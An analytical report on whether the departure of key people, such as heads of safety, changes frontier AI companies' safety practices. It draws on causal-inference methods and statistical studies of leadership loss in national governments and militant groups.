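# Does removing key individuals change the course of AI development organizations?

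## What counts as removing a key individual and changing an organization's course

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general AI models. Much of the work that limits harm from these models happens inside the companies, where staff test models before release, hold some back, and do research meant to make later ones safer. Some of this work depends on written rules and boards with the power to enforce them, and some depends on particular people with the standing to insist on it. Because those people can leave, how much of the work depends on them matters to the companies' regulators, employees and board members.

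If a company's safety tests continue after its head of safety leaves, that doesn't show whether the company has lost anything. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would fill the post for the time being. Suppose that at an invented company, the successor runs the same tests on each new model and writes the same report. Perhaps the company has lost nothing, since organizations create offices so that work can continue when the people holding them leave. Or perhaps the old head would have stopped a release over a bad result and the new one won't, in which case the loss stays hidden until a bad result turns up.

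Four companies come up most often in discussions of such departures. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. Anthropic began in 2021, when the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to start it, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research site. Dario Amodei is chief executive, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public. Google DeepMind grew out of DeepMind, a London start-up founded in 2010 that Google bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, still leads it. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023. It merged early in 2026 with SpaceX, the rocket company where Musk is chief executive, and took the name SpaceXAI five months later, according to Moon (2026), *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. The Information's *Elon Musk’s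 AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, however, calls the group SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### Removal, key individuals and safety practices

Removal means the loss of a leader, whether by resignation, dismissal, illness or death. Companies use a similarly broad definition when they describe this risk to investors. SpaceX's share-sale filing, quoted in Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026), covers loss through "death, disability, or otherwise" as well as a leader's unwillingness to continue. SpaceX lists a leader's divided attention as a separate risk in the same filing, which seems right because a distracted leader still holds the post and can refocus on it. This report discusses killings only as data from the literature on conflict and political violence.

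How a key individual leaves affects what they leave behind. Someone who resigns may spend three months briefing a successor, or take half the team with them. Someone the board dismisses may lose access to the building that afternoon. A sudden death allows no handover, and a long illness can be even more awkward because for months nobody has clear authority to take over.

It is harder to define what makes an individual key. The obvious criterion is formal power, the right to make a decision or to appoint the people who make it. The people the press focuses on don't always hold that power. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, works within an arrangement, described in the company's filing, in which a trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, and a single share held by a company of the seven co-founders will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.

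Someone can also be key because of their expertise. An engineer who manages no one may be the only person who remembers why the team set a danger threshold where it did, or which test makes a model look safer than it is. Others are key because the staff trust them. Colleagues bring them their worries, believe them when they say a model is safe enough, and might leave if they do. One person can have any of these without the others. A board can hand over a title in a day, but a successor has to learn the expertise and may never earn the trust.

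A safety practice is a repeated activity that aims to limit harm from AI models, such as testing before release, withholding a model or funding safety research. A company that has withheld a model only once does not have a practice of withholding models. Most of these companies also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A practice is distinct from the document that describes it, because a company can keep the same framework online while doing less testing.

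The practice is also distinct from the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that it had, and OpenAI maintains that the team remains. Even if that dispute were resolved, an outsider would still want to know who carries out the assessments now and how thoroughly. For safety, continuity means that a practice keeps the same standard after the person who led it leaves. That standard includes the depth of the tests and whether a bad result can still stop a release.

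### Surviving, keeping direction and keeping care

An organization's course is what it does over time. A claim that a departure "changed the course" can mean that the organization ceased to exist, that it survived but changed direction (its aims and pace), or that it kept its direction but became more or less careful.

A hypothetical company that builds general-purpose models loses its head of safety. Two years later it is larger, sells the same kind of product and releases models on the same schedule, so by most business measures the departure did no damage. But testers now get four days with each model, down from six weeks.

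A laboratory can also change direction without becoming less careful. Suppose a founder who wanted AI for medical research retires, and the successor drops medicine to sell coding software. The staff who test the models keep their jobs, their budget and their power to delay a release.

An organization can also fail to survive while its practices continue. For example, a small company might go bankrupt after its founder dies, and a rival might hire its whole safety team, which then runs the same tests on the rival's models. Sometimes it is unclear whether an organization has survived. xAI no longer exists as a separate company, but its work continues inside SpaceX under the same founder, so a researcher counting surviving organizations would need a rule for such cases.

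The distinction between surviving and staying on course matters when applying evidence from one field to another. Studies of militant groups, for instance, often measure whether a group outlived its leader, partly because researchers can date the end of a group. A frontier AI company could easily survive the loss of its leader but stop doing what outsiders most needed it to do.

### What would have happened anyway

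The effect of losing someone is the difference between what the organization did and what it would have done had the person stayed. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, what it would have done, because it never happened. The same difficulty arises in medicine. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) describes causal effects as contrasts between potential outcomes in the same group of people, meaning how they would fare with a treatment and how they would fare without it.

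Comparing a company before and after a departure can overstate or understate the departure's effect. Suppose a company tests each model for eight weeks, its head of safety leaves, and a year later the tests take five. If competition had become so fierce that the old head would also have agreed to five weeks, the departure made no difference. Now suppose the tests still take eight weeks a year later, but the models have become far more capable and the old head would have pushed for twelve. The before-and-after comparison shows no change, yet the company is four weeks of testing short. A safety head's departure can therefore matter even when the tests continue as before, and given how quickly AI models improve, such cases may not be rare.

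"Had the person stayed" is also ambiguous. Suppose a company puts its safety staff under the head of research, and the head of safety then quits. We can compare what follows with a world in which the head of safety stayed under the new arrangement, or with one in which the reorganization never happened and the head of safety stayed with the old powers. The second comparison adds the effect of the reorganization to that of the departure, so it will usually make the loss look bigger. People who disagree about how much a departure mattered may be making different comparisons.

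Leaders do not leave at random, which creates a selection problem. A head of safety may resign because the company has already decided to test less, in which case that decision caused both the resignation and the weaker tests. Observers who see a decline after a departure will tend to blame the departure. Even the order of events can be hard to establish. Stan's article opens with Heidecke leaving "following an internal restructuring", but the line under the headline mentions "the reorganisation that follows his exit".

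Selection can also make a loss look harmless. A careful leader may wait to retire until a good deputy is ready and the procedures are written down. Such departures go smoothly because the leader chose when to leave, so they are not good evidence that a sudden loss would go as well.

Economists faced the same problem when they asked whether national leaders affect economic growth. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, point to evidence that American voters are more likely to re-elect incumbents during a boom, and that fast growth makes coups less likely. So a change of leader and a change in growth can coincide even if leaders have no influence on growth.

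### Sudden deaths and near misses

One way to avoid selection is to study losses whose timing had nothing to do with the state of the organization. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the losses happen roughly as if a scientist had assigned them at random. Jones and Olken studied the deaths of national leaders in office. Their data include 105 such deaths between 1945 and 2000, of which 65 were from natural causes and 12 were accidents. They excluded the other 28, which were assassinations, because a killing may result from changes already under way in the country. Of the remaining 77 deaths, 57 had good enough growth figures to use.

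An invented example shows why the method is useful. Sixty AI companies each test their models for ten weeks. At twenty of them the head of safety resigns, and a year later testing is down to six weeks on average. At another twenty the head of safety dies in an accident, and testing falls to nine weeks. At the last twenty nobody leaves, and it falls to nine and a half. Compared with the companies where nobody left, testing fell by an extra three and a half weeks after a resignation but only an extra half week after a death. If the companies and their safety heads were otherwise alike, losing a head of safety shortens testing by half a week, and the other three weeks lost after resignations are due to whatever led those people to resign.

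Jones and Olken put the reasoning into a small model. A country's growth in a given year is a fixed amount for that country, plus θ times the quality of its leader, plus random noise. If θ is zero, leaders make no difference. They compare average growth in the T years before a death with average growth in the T years after it. Across many deaths, the variance of that change, which measures how widely it scatters, should be

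2σ²/T + 2θ²s²(1 − ρ)

where σ² is the variance of the yearly noise, s² is the variance in quality among leaders, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of a leader and that of the successor. The noise term, 2σ²/T, is there whether leaders matter or not. Anything beyond it is the leaders' contribution. The test looks for unusually large changes in either direction, because the death of a bad leader may raise growth just as the death of a good one may lower it.

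If successors closely resemble the people they replace, ρ is near one, the leaders' term nearly vanishes, and the test finds nothing even when leaders have a strong effect. Jones and Olken state this limitation explicitly. A positive result means that leaders affect outcomes, that they differ enough from one another for a change to show, and that the difference is large relative to the ordinary fluctuations in their countries. A null result could mean that any one of these conditions failed. Similarly, if a safety team keeps running the same tests after its leader leaves, the practice may not depend on who leads the team, or the company may have happened to promote a deputy with the same convictions. In the second case, the practice still depends on a person and may change at the next succession.

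They also ran a version of the test that assumes less about how growth behaves. It ranks the change in growth around a leader's death against the changes in the same country at other dates. This comparison is useful even for a single company. If testing time has risen or fallen by two weeks in most years, a two-week fall after a departure is weak evidence that the departure had an effect.

Assassination attempts also provide a source of chance, because luck partly determines whether the leader dies. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken collected attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. They used the countries where the leader survived to estimate what would have happened in the other countries had their leaders lived.

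For a boardroom version, suppose 100 boards vote on whether to dismiss the chief executive, and one director's vote decides each outcome. Fifty executives are dismissed, and 20 of their companies drop a safety practice within the year. Of the 50 companies whose executives stay, 10 drop one. The estimated effect of dismissal is 20 percentage points, the difference between 40 and 20 percent. A comparison with companies that never held a vote would be worse, because it would mix the effect of the dismissal with the effect of the trouble that led to it. The design still has weaknesses. Directors know one another and count votes beforehand, so the result of a narrow vote isn't random. An executive who survives by one vote may also behave differently afterwards, so the design strictly compares losing a leader with nearly losing one.

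There are too few frontier AI companies for either study design. Evidence of this quality has to come from other kinds of organizations, and how well it applies to AI companies depends on how similar those organizations are to them.

### Reading a hazard ratio

Research on how long groups last often reports hazard ratios. A hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given period to those that have not yet experienced it, and a hazard ratio is the hazard in one set of organizations divided by the hazard in another. For example, if 10 percent of the organizations that exist at the start of a year and have lost their leader collapse during that year, compared with 5 percent of those that have not lost their leader, the hazard ratio is 2.

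At these rates, about 41 percent of the leaderless organizations and about 23 percent of the others collapse within five years, a ratio of 1.8. Within twenty years, the figures are 88 and 64 percent, and the ratio is under 1.4. A hazard ratio of 2 therefore does not mean that losing a leader doubles the chance of eventual collapse. Dumas and Stensrud stress this difference between a momentary rate and an accumulated risk. They also advise looking at the underlying rates. A hazard ratio of 2 could equally describe a rise from 1 to 2 percent a year, which most organizations would survive for a long time.

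Their more troubling point is that a form of selection returns even when treatment is assigned at random. After the first period, a hazard ratio compares only survivors, and the harder-hit group has already lost more of its weakest members. Suppose half of all organizations are sturdy, with a 2 percent yearly hazard of collapse, and half are fragile, with a 20 percent hazard, and that losing a leader doubles the hazard for both. The overall ratio is 2 in the first year but about 1.2 by the fifth, although the effect on each kind of organization has not changed. By then, most of the fragile organizations that lost a leader have collapsed, leaving mostly sturdy ones in that group. A reader who saw only the yearly ratios could wrongly conclude that organizations recover over time from losing a leader, although none do in this example.

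## Survival after losing a leader: studies of militant groups

Militant groups provide the largest statistical record of organizations losing their leaders. Governments have killed or captured hundreds of these leaders since 1945, and others have died of illness, resigned or lost power to their own followers. Researchers call the capture or killing of a group's top leader "leadership decapitation".

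Studies disagree about how losing a leader affects militant groups. *When Heads Roll* (2009), by the political scientist Jenna Jordan, found that groups that lost a leader collapsed less often than groups that did not. Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) found instead that groups were several times more likely to end after losing a leader. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) examined wars against insurgents and found that governments won more often in years when they removed the leader than in years when they tried and failed.

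All three studies measure whether a group survived or lost its war, so none can show whether a surviving group kept its aims or habits. Price expects leaders to matter more in militant groups than in companies, because militant groups are violent, secret and held together by shared values. If that is right, the effects in these studies are probably larger than they would be in a company.

### Counting the groups that ended

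Jordan examined 298 incidents from 1945 to 2004 in which governments targeted militant leaders, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Of the groups that lost a leader, 53 percent collapsed, while 70 percent of those that never lost one were no longer active. Jordan concluded that removing a leader does not make a group more likely to collapse and sometimes helps it survive.

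Price compiled a new list of 207 groups from 65 countries, active at some point between 1970 and 2008. A group normally needed at least four attacks, including at least one fatal one, to be included. Price counted a group as starting with its first attack and ending with its last, provided two years then passed without another. The list covers 204 captures or killings of top leaders and 95 cases in which a group lost its top leader in some other way.

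A table in the article allows the same comparison Jordan made. Of the 131 groups that lost a leader to capture or killing, 93 (71 percent) had ended by 2008. Of the other 76, 44 (58 percent) had ended. The rate was therefore 13 percentage points higher among groups that lost a leader, whereas Jordan found a 17-point gap in the opposite direction.

| Groups | Ended, among those that lost a leader | Ended, among the others |
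|---|---|---|
| Jordan, all groups | 53% | 70% |
| Price, all groups | 71% (93 of 131) | 58% (44 of 76) |
| Price, fewer than 100 members | 97% (36 of 37) | 73% (8 of 11) |
| Price, 100 to 999 members | 62% (39 of 63) | 54% (13 of 24) |
| Price, 1,000 to 10,000 members | 56% (14 of 25) | 48% (13 of 27) |
| Price, more than 10,000 members | 67% (4 of 6) | 71% (10 of 14) |

The text of Price's article does not quite match these counts. The table has 137 ended groups and 70 active ones, while the text has 131 and 76. The text may have mistakenly used the numbers of groups that did and did not lose a leader, which are also 131 and 76. But the counts of religious groups differ too (21 ended in the table, 19 in the text), so it seems more likely that a few groups changed category between drafts. The direction of the result holds either way. If six of the groups the table lists as ended were really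 still active, and all six had lost a leader, 66 percent of the groups that lost a leader would have ended, against 58 percent of the others. If none of the six had lost a leader, the figures would be 71 and 50 percent.

### More time in which to lose a leader

Neither pair of percentages accounts for how long each group existed. In a hypothetical set of 200 groups, losing a leader makes no difference to survival. Half the groups fall apart after two years for other reasons, and the other half are still active after twenty. If every active group has a 10 percent chance of losing its leader each year, about 19 of the short-lived groups will lose one before they end, and about 88 of the long-lived groups will lose one within the twenty years.

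Of the 107 groups that ever lost a leader, 19 (18 percent) have ended, compared with 81 (87 percent) of the 93 that never lost one. The difference arises because groups that survived longer had more time in which to lose a leader, not because losing a leader kept them alive.

This bias could account for some or all of Jordan's 17 points. It also biases Price's raw shares the same way, so his 13 points may understate the harm from losing a leader. Group size biases them the other way, because the smallest groups ended most often and were also more likely to lose a leader. Of the 48 groups with fewer than 100 members, 37 lost a leader, compared with 6 of the 20 with more than 10,000. Giving both columns the same mix of sizes narrows the gap to about ten points.

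Price's main analysis deals with the timing problem by comparing groups of the same age. It uses the Cox model, a standard tool for estimating hazard ratios, in which a group's hazard at age t is

h(t) = h₀(t) exp(β′x)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at that age, x is a list of facts about the group, including whether it has lost a leader, and β is the list of their weights. A group counts as leader-intact until it loses its leader, so the years it survived before the loss no longer make the loss look harmless.

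Price ran this model with three assumptions about how long the effect of losing a leader lasts: the rest of the group's life, two years, or only the year of the loss. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end, depending on the assumption.

The model also controls for a group's size, ideology, allies and rivals, and for the income per head of the country it fought. Groups facing richer countries ended sooner. Income per head is used to measure a government's capability, because capable governments are better at both finding leaders and dismantling the rest of the group. Price admits that the measure is imperfect, and any capability it misses will show up as an effect of losing the leader.

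### The two-year window and the choice of groups

Price blames much of his disagreement with Jordan on her time limit. By his account, she asked whether a group survived for more than two years after losing its leader. He thinks this test is too strict, and compares it to judging chemotherapy by its short-term side effects. In his own data, only 40 of the 131 groups, about 30 percent, ended within two years.

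Jordan (2012), reviewing both 2012 articles in *Article Review 15*, focused on the other 70 percent of groups. If those groups took longer to end, some of them ten years after losing their leader, then something else may have ended them. This is a fair objection for any single group. A group that loses its leader in 1990 and disbands in 2000 has been through ten years of arrests, splits and changes of government. Comparing it with other groups of the same age removes part of the problem, since those groups also went through ten eventful years, but the problem remains if governments then pressed hardest against the groups whose leaders they had already caught.

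The time limit cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Price still found a raised hazard in the version of the model that stops counting after two years. The choice of comparison probably matters more. Groups on Price's list lasted about 16 years on average, which implies roughly a 6 percent chance of ending in any one year and 12 percent in any two. Thirty percent ended within two years of losing a leader, which is well above that rate but also well below half, so Jordan is also right that most groups outlive their leader by years.

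Jordan's two percentages may not cover the same length of time. The 70 percent must cover the groups' whole recorded lives, because a group that never lost a leader has no loss from which to count two years. If the 53 percent includes only collapses within two years of a loss, part of the gap comes from that shorter period.

The two lists also contain different groups. One widely used database has 856 entries, including the Autonomous Decorators, whose only attack was throwing bags of paint at Germany's interior ministry in 2001. Groups like this vanish quickly without losing a leader, so including them raises the number of collapses among groups that didn't lose one. Price's minimum of four attacks mostly excludes them, which also makes militant groups in general look much longer-lived. Scholars have often repeated terrorism researcher David Rapoport's guess that perhaps 90 percent of terrorist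 groups last less than a year, but the groups on Price's list that ended had lasted 13.9 years on average.

A note in Johnston's article shows that Jordan's incidents also include the loss of senior figures below the top, while Price counted only top leaders and co-leaders. If deputies are easier to replace than leaders, including them will make losing a leader look less damaging.

Jordan has since expanded her evidence to more than 1,000 events involving 180 groups, for a book that Tankel introduces to a panel of reviewers in *No Silver Bullets*. One reviewer, Craig Whiteside, finds the book's conclusions convincing but objects to using attacks to measure how well a group has recovered. The book counts five attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006, but Whiteside's database has 1,104 public statements from the movement that year, more than 90 percent of them claiming at least one attack. Survival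 is a blunt measure, but researchers can count it, and Price had chosen it partly to avoid this sort of problem, since the main database of attacks lists the perpetrator as unknown in 36 percent of cases.

### How the effect changes with time

Price found that the hazard ratio falls over time, and gives a formula for it:

exp(2.17 − 0.073t)

where t is a number of years. At t = 0 the ratio is about 8.8. It is 4.2 at ten years and 2.0 at twenty, halving roughly every nine and a half years.

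The article is inconsistent about what t counts. In the main text, Price treats it as the group's age. He reports that a group in its first year is 8.757 times more likely to end if it loses its leader, and concludes that losing a leader does the most damage to young groups. But the footnote with the formula refers to years after the loss, and the main text also describes the effect as shrinking each year after a leader is removed.

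The two readings of t give very different results for a group that loses its leader at the age of fifteen. If t is the group's age, the ratio is 2.9 straight after the loss and 2.0 five years later. If t is the time since the loss, the ratio is 8.8 at first and still 6.1 after five years. t is probably the group's age, because the model measures time from a group's first attack. In that case, an old organization can lose its leader at comparatively low risk. If t is instead the time since the loss, as the footnote says, an organization of any age is in the most danger immediately after losing its leader.

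Some of the decline may occur only because the most fragile groups collapse early, not because groups get better at coping with losing a leader. Dumas and Stensrud describe this problem.

At twenty years, the formula gives a hazard ratio of 2.0, so losing a leader still doubles the hazard. The ratio does not reach 1 until just before year thirty. Price's claim that the loss may have no effect after about twenty years therefore makes sense only as a statement about statistical uncertainty. Few groups live that long, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a ratio of 1, although a doubling remains the best single estimate. The formula also makes the effect shrink by the same proportion every year, so its values for old groups depend partly on what happened to young ones.

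### Resignations, oustings and natural deaths

Company leaders usually leave by resignation, dismissal or illness, and Price's data on militant groups include comparable losses. In a model that counts only the year of the loss, the hazard ratio is 7.2 after a killing or capture, 5.8 after a group ousts its leader and 4.7 after a resignation. The estimates are too imprecise to say that the hazard differs between these kinds of departure.

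A leader may resign because the group is already finished, so we can't conclude from the 4.7 figure that resignations destroy groups. The 95 losses by other routes also include leaders who accepted a ceasefire and entered politics, which is close to the definition of a militant group's end. If Price counted those as resignations, some of the link between resigning and ending comes from how the categories were defined.

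Natural deaths, which for Price include accidents, are more informative, for the same reason Jones and Olken used them. Price gives their number as 16 in the text but 11 in a footnote. No group ended in the same year as such a death, so the one-year model gives no ratio for them. A model in which the effect lasts for the rest of the group's life gives a ratio of 2.5, with a p-value of 0.07. This means that if these deaths had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 7 percent of the time. The fair comparison is with the ratio of almost 3.5 that Price found for all kinds of loss together, also assuming a lasting effect, rather than with the 7.2.

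Price takes the 2.5 as a sign that the larger ratios don't arise only because failing groups lose their leaders. That is reasonable, but none of the 16 groups whose leaders died naturally ended in the year of the death, which suggests otherwise. In the one-year model, all kinds of loss together multiply the hazard by 6.5. If natural deaths did the same, and a group with its leader in place had a 3 percent chance of ending in a given year (half the average rate on the list), about three of the 16 should have ended in the year of the death.

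So much of the immediate danger to a group when its leader is captured, ousted or resigns may come from the circumstances that led to the leader's removal or resignation. Sixteen deaths are too few to be sure, and some of the leaders who died had long illnesses, which gave their groups time to prepare.

Price reports that groups still led by a founder were less likely to end than other groups, but could not show that capturing or killing a founder did more damage than capturing or killing a later leader.

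### Failed attempts as a comparison

Johnston addressed the selection problem by comparing successful and failed attempts to remove leaders, as Jones and Olken had done for assassinations. The study covers 90 government campaigns against insurgents (guerrilla forces that operate among civilians) between 1975 and 2003. Using news reports, Johnston identified 118 attempts to kill or capture a top leader, of which 46 succeeded.

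Comparing successful and failed attempts works only if luck decides most of the outcomes. Luck clearly decided some, as when a Chechen leader survived because his itinerary changed shortly before a planned attack. Johnston left out rumoured plots that never went ahead and operations in which the leader had already escaped, because factors other than chance may have affected those outcomes. He also checked whether successes and failures took place in similar conditions. The countries had similar political systems, incomes and armies, and the fighting took place in similar terrain at similar distances from the capital. The only noticeable difference was in population, with a p-value of 0.07.

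A check like this covers only what a researcher can measure. Johnston notes elsewhere in the article that governments sometimes find a leader using information from the leader's own followers. A group whose members inform on their leader is more likely to lose that leader, and probably more likely to lose the war.

War was 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of a successful attempt to remove an insurgent leader than in the year of a failed one, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. The margins of error are wide, from about 12 to 43 points for the war ending and from 18 to 46 for a government victory. About 9 percent of campaigns ended in an average year, so on these figures roughly two-thirds of insurgencies fought on past the year in which they lost their leader. Some did so repeatedly; the GIA, an Algerian group, appears five times in Johnston's list of successful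 attempts between 1992 and 2002.

The gap in outcomes between successful and failed attempts could also arise because failed attempts strengthen a group, for example by making people angry at the government. Johnston tested this by comparing both kinds of attempt with similar years without an attempt. After a success, the war was 28 percentage points more likely to end and the government was about 29 points more likely to win. After a failure, the differences were close to zero, so backlash does not seem to explain the gap.

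Jordan thought failed attempts were not a good enough comparison, because a group that survives one attempt may lose its leader in another. She wanted a comparison with the whole lifespans of groups that never lost a leader. The years without attempts only partly meet this objection, because some of them came after a group had already lost a leader. She also thought that ending the data in 2003 left out many later losses that groups had survived, but Johnston's list of successful attempts includes five from 2004 to 2009.

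Her more serious point is that insurgent groups differ from terrorist groups and may depend more on their leaders. Jordan concedes that the boundary between the two is unclear. Megan Stewart, another reviewer, blurs it further by arguing that the features that help a terrorist group survive the loss of its leader are the same ones that make it an insurgent movement.

Johnston looked only at the year of the attempt, a shorter period than Jordan's two years, and still found a large effect. This is further evidence that the length of the period is not the main reason the studies disagree.

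### Agreement on age, dispute over size

Jordan and Price both find that older groups cope better with losing a leader. In *When Heads Roll*, groups less than ten years old were the most likely to collapse after losing a leader, and groups more than forty years old always survived. The collapse rate was lower among groups that lost a leader than among those that did not, by 7 percent for groups under twenty and by about 20 percent for groups between twenty and thirty. (These seem to be percentage points, because Jordan also describes her overall gap of 17 points as almost 20 percent.) Jordan attributes older groups' resilience to their tendency to have more bureaucracy. She notes that both she and Price found that the effect weakened markedly at around twenty years.

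Johnston's results seem to contradict the idea that age protects a group, but the evidence is weak. In campaigns of up to ten years, a successful attempt to remove a leader raised the chance of government victory by 28 percentage points, and in longer campaigns by 46. Jordan replied that a single division at ten years was too coarse, and that splitting the older groups further might have changed the result. The 18-point difference could also easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about as large and only 27 observations come from the longer campaigns. The length of a campaign is only an indirect measure of a group's age.

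Jordan and Price disagree about whether a militant group's size affects how it withstands the loss of a leader. Jordan found that groups with fewer than 100 members were fragile and that groups with more than 500 rarely collapsed after losing a leader. Among groups of 500 to 1,000, the collapse rate was 46 percentage points lower for those that had lost a leader than for those that had not. Price found that size made no significant difference to how long groups lasted or how they responded to a loss. However, his categories don't test Jordan's 500-member threshold very well, because he put groups of 100 to 999 members in a single category.

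The raw counts in Price's table weakly support Jordan's conclusion. Among the smallest groups, the share that ended was 25 percentage points higher for those that had lost a leader than for those that had not. The difference was about 8 points in the two middle categories, while among the largest groups the share was 5 points lower for those that had lost a leader. But only 11 of the smallest groups kept their leaders and only 6 of the largest lost one, so a few cases could reverse the pattern. Another survival study, *Determinants of the Demise of Terrorist Organizations*, finds that larger groups generally last longer. That contradicts part of what Price found, but the reasons a group lasts may not help it survive the loss of a leader.

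The evidence that losing a leader raises a group's risk of collapse is stronger than the evidence that it lowers the risk, because Price and Johnston made better comparisons than Jordan's raw shares allow. It is less certain how much of the added risk comes from the loss itself, because there are few natural deaths to study. Jordan herself called Johnston's statistical findings "robust and important", but she found that neither his article nor Price's adequately explained why some groups collapse after losing a leader while others carry on.

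## When the lost leader was a restraint on others

In Price's data, about 70 percent of militant groups were still active two years after losing a leader. A few researchers have studied what such groups did next. Some found that the groups attacked more often or turned on civilians, and concluded that the old leaders had been restraining their members. If they are right, an AI company that loses someone who had been restraining colleagues could also survive and become less careful.

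### Why members slip out of control

Economists call the underlying difficulty a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to act for it, but the two want different things and the principal can only partly control what the agent does. *What Terrorist Leaders Want* (Abrahms, Mroszczyk and Beauchamp, 2016) describes a growing body of work that treats militant leaders as principals and lower-level members as agents.

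A leader controls members by telling them what to do and then rewarding or punishing them. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) gives two reasons why this control should weaken when a leader dies. The successor is probably worse at it, at least at first, since otherwise they might already have been in charge. The successor also has a reason to avoid giving orders and disciplining members, since both can reveal where a leader is hiding.

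Weaker control leads to more violence only if the members want more violence than the leader does. In *Why Groups Use Terrorism*, the political scientist Max Abrahms (2015) gives several reasons they might. Junior members may commit atrocities to win promotion. They have fewer resources than the leaders, so they choose easier targets. They also have less experience, so they are less likely to understand that attacks on civilians tend to harden governments against a group's demands.

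Research on individuals offers some support. *Who Is More Violent in Extremist Groups?* (Jasko and LaFree, 2019), a study of more than 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States, found that leaders were more committed to their group's ideology than followers but less likely to take part in violence. But leaders may order attacks without taking part in them, so the finding doesn't show what they want their members to do.

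Letters between al-Qaeda's leaders are better evidence of that. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022) draws on more than 400 documents from the compound where American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. In 2010 bin Laden advised the group's Yemeni branch to show restraint and perhaps agree to a truce with the government. The head of the branch replied that he was "surprised by the Father Sheikh Usama's words" and listed his objections. A year earlier, when the branch had trouble reaching the leadership, it made its own decisions, including a kidnapping that its head admitted had gone badly.

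The documents don't show that the leaders lost control across the whole organization, though. Some members were already resisting orders in 2008, before the leaders cut back their meetings and messages. A shortage of money may also explain part of the later disobedience. Other branches still followed orders. The North African branch, for example, changed its ransom demands to France after bin Laden issued a statement.

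### What groups did next

*Explaining Terrorism* (Abrahms and Potter, 2015) found that militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa were more likely to attack civilians if they lacked centralized leadership. (An earlier version, *Explaining Violence Against Civilians* (Stam and Potter, 2013), covered more than a hundred groups.) The paper also found that groups in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan became much less selective in their violence after drone strikes had weakened their leadership. In a case study of the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group, it argues that the group turned to terrorism during the uprising of the early 2000s because pressure on its leaders freed low-level members to act as they already wanted to.

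The comparison between groups is the weakest part, because groups without central leadership may differ from the others in many ways. *Leadership Matters* (Abrahms and Mierau, 2017) dealt with this by comparing successful attempts to kill leaders with failed ones, as Johnston had done. In both the Afghanistan-Pakistan region and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, groups shifted their violence from military to civilian targets after a successful attempt. Of the explanations considered, the one with the most evidence was that power had passed to less restrained, lower-level members.

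Rigterink objects that this study had to treat all the groups in the Afghanistan-Pakistan region as one. Strikes became more likely to kill their targets over time, so a general change in the fighting could look like an effect of losing leaders. Rigterink instead followed thirteen groups month by month from 2004 to 2015, and so could account for lasting differences between groups and for changes that affected all of them at once.

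Reports on the drone campaign in Pakistan described 137 strikes as aimed at a leader, but they tended to exaggerate the targets' importance. Rigterink therefore used only the 45 strikes in which a separate Stanford University project also recognized the target as a leader. The leader died in 15 of these strikes and survived in 30.

Compared with the months after a failed strike, the group's attacks after a leader's death were 47.7 percent higher in the second month, 70.3 percent higher in the third and 52.5 percent higher in the sixth. In the first, fourth and fifth months, the estimated increases were between 10 and 23 percent, small enough to be due to chance. When the leader survived, attacks did not change detectably.

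The effect faded after about seven months. Rigterink found no significant fall in attacks afterwards that would cancel the increase, as there might have been if groups had only brought forward attacks planned for later. Over fifteen months, attacks were still up by 17 percent on average, compared with 36 percent over the first six.

### Loss of control and its rivals

More attacks after a leader's death need not mean that members had slipped out of control. Rigterink tested three other explanations:

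| Explanation | What it predicts | What Rigterink found |
|---|---|---|
| Lost capacity: the group replaces a few large attacks with many small ones | More failed attacks, fewer victims per attack, fewer attacks on well-defended targets | No consistent sign of any of these |
| Backlash: civilian deaths in the strikes bring the group recruits | More attacks after strikes that kill civilians | No increase |
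| Signaling: the group wants to show that it is still strong | More attacks on military targets and more attacks that the group claims, soon after the death | Both kinds rose, but total attacks did not rise clearly until the second month |
| Loss of control: members do what the leader would have stopped | More attacks that the group does not claim, more splits and infighting | All of these rose |

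Signaling is the most serious rival explanation to a loss of restraint, and revenge would produce much the same pattern. Neither explains why groups also carried out more unclaimed attacks after losing a leader. Leaders sometimes disown attacks that could lose them public support, so unclaimed attacks roughly indicate that members are acting on their own. The evidence on infighting is limited, with only forty cases in the whole dataset.

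Rigterink also counts a rise in attacks on civilians as evidence for loss of control. But the dataset classes more than 99 percent of all attacks as attacks on civilian targets, so this is nearly the same result as the rise in total attacks. Attacks on military targets rose by about 70 to 80 percent in the same three months. The study supports the claim that groups became more violent, but not Abrahms and Mierau's finding that they moved from military targets to civilian ones.

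A bigger weakness is that the result depends heavily on al-Qaeda, which accounts for six of the fifteen deaths. Rigterink's count of its attacks includes those by its branches in Iraq, Yemen and North Africa. Counting only attacks by al-Qaeda itself and its South Asian branch removes about 98 percent of the total, and the effect disappears. Rigterink defends the wider count by arguing that some branch leaders spent time in Pakistan and that al-Qaeda's leadership at least tried to direct the branches. The increase also came mainly from attacks outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, where a new leader in Pakistan would find it hardest to impose orders. But these branches had their own commanders and fought their own wars, so their attacks could have risen for local reasons.

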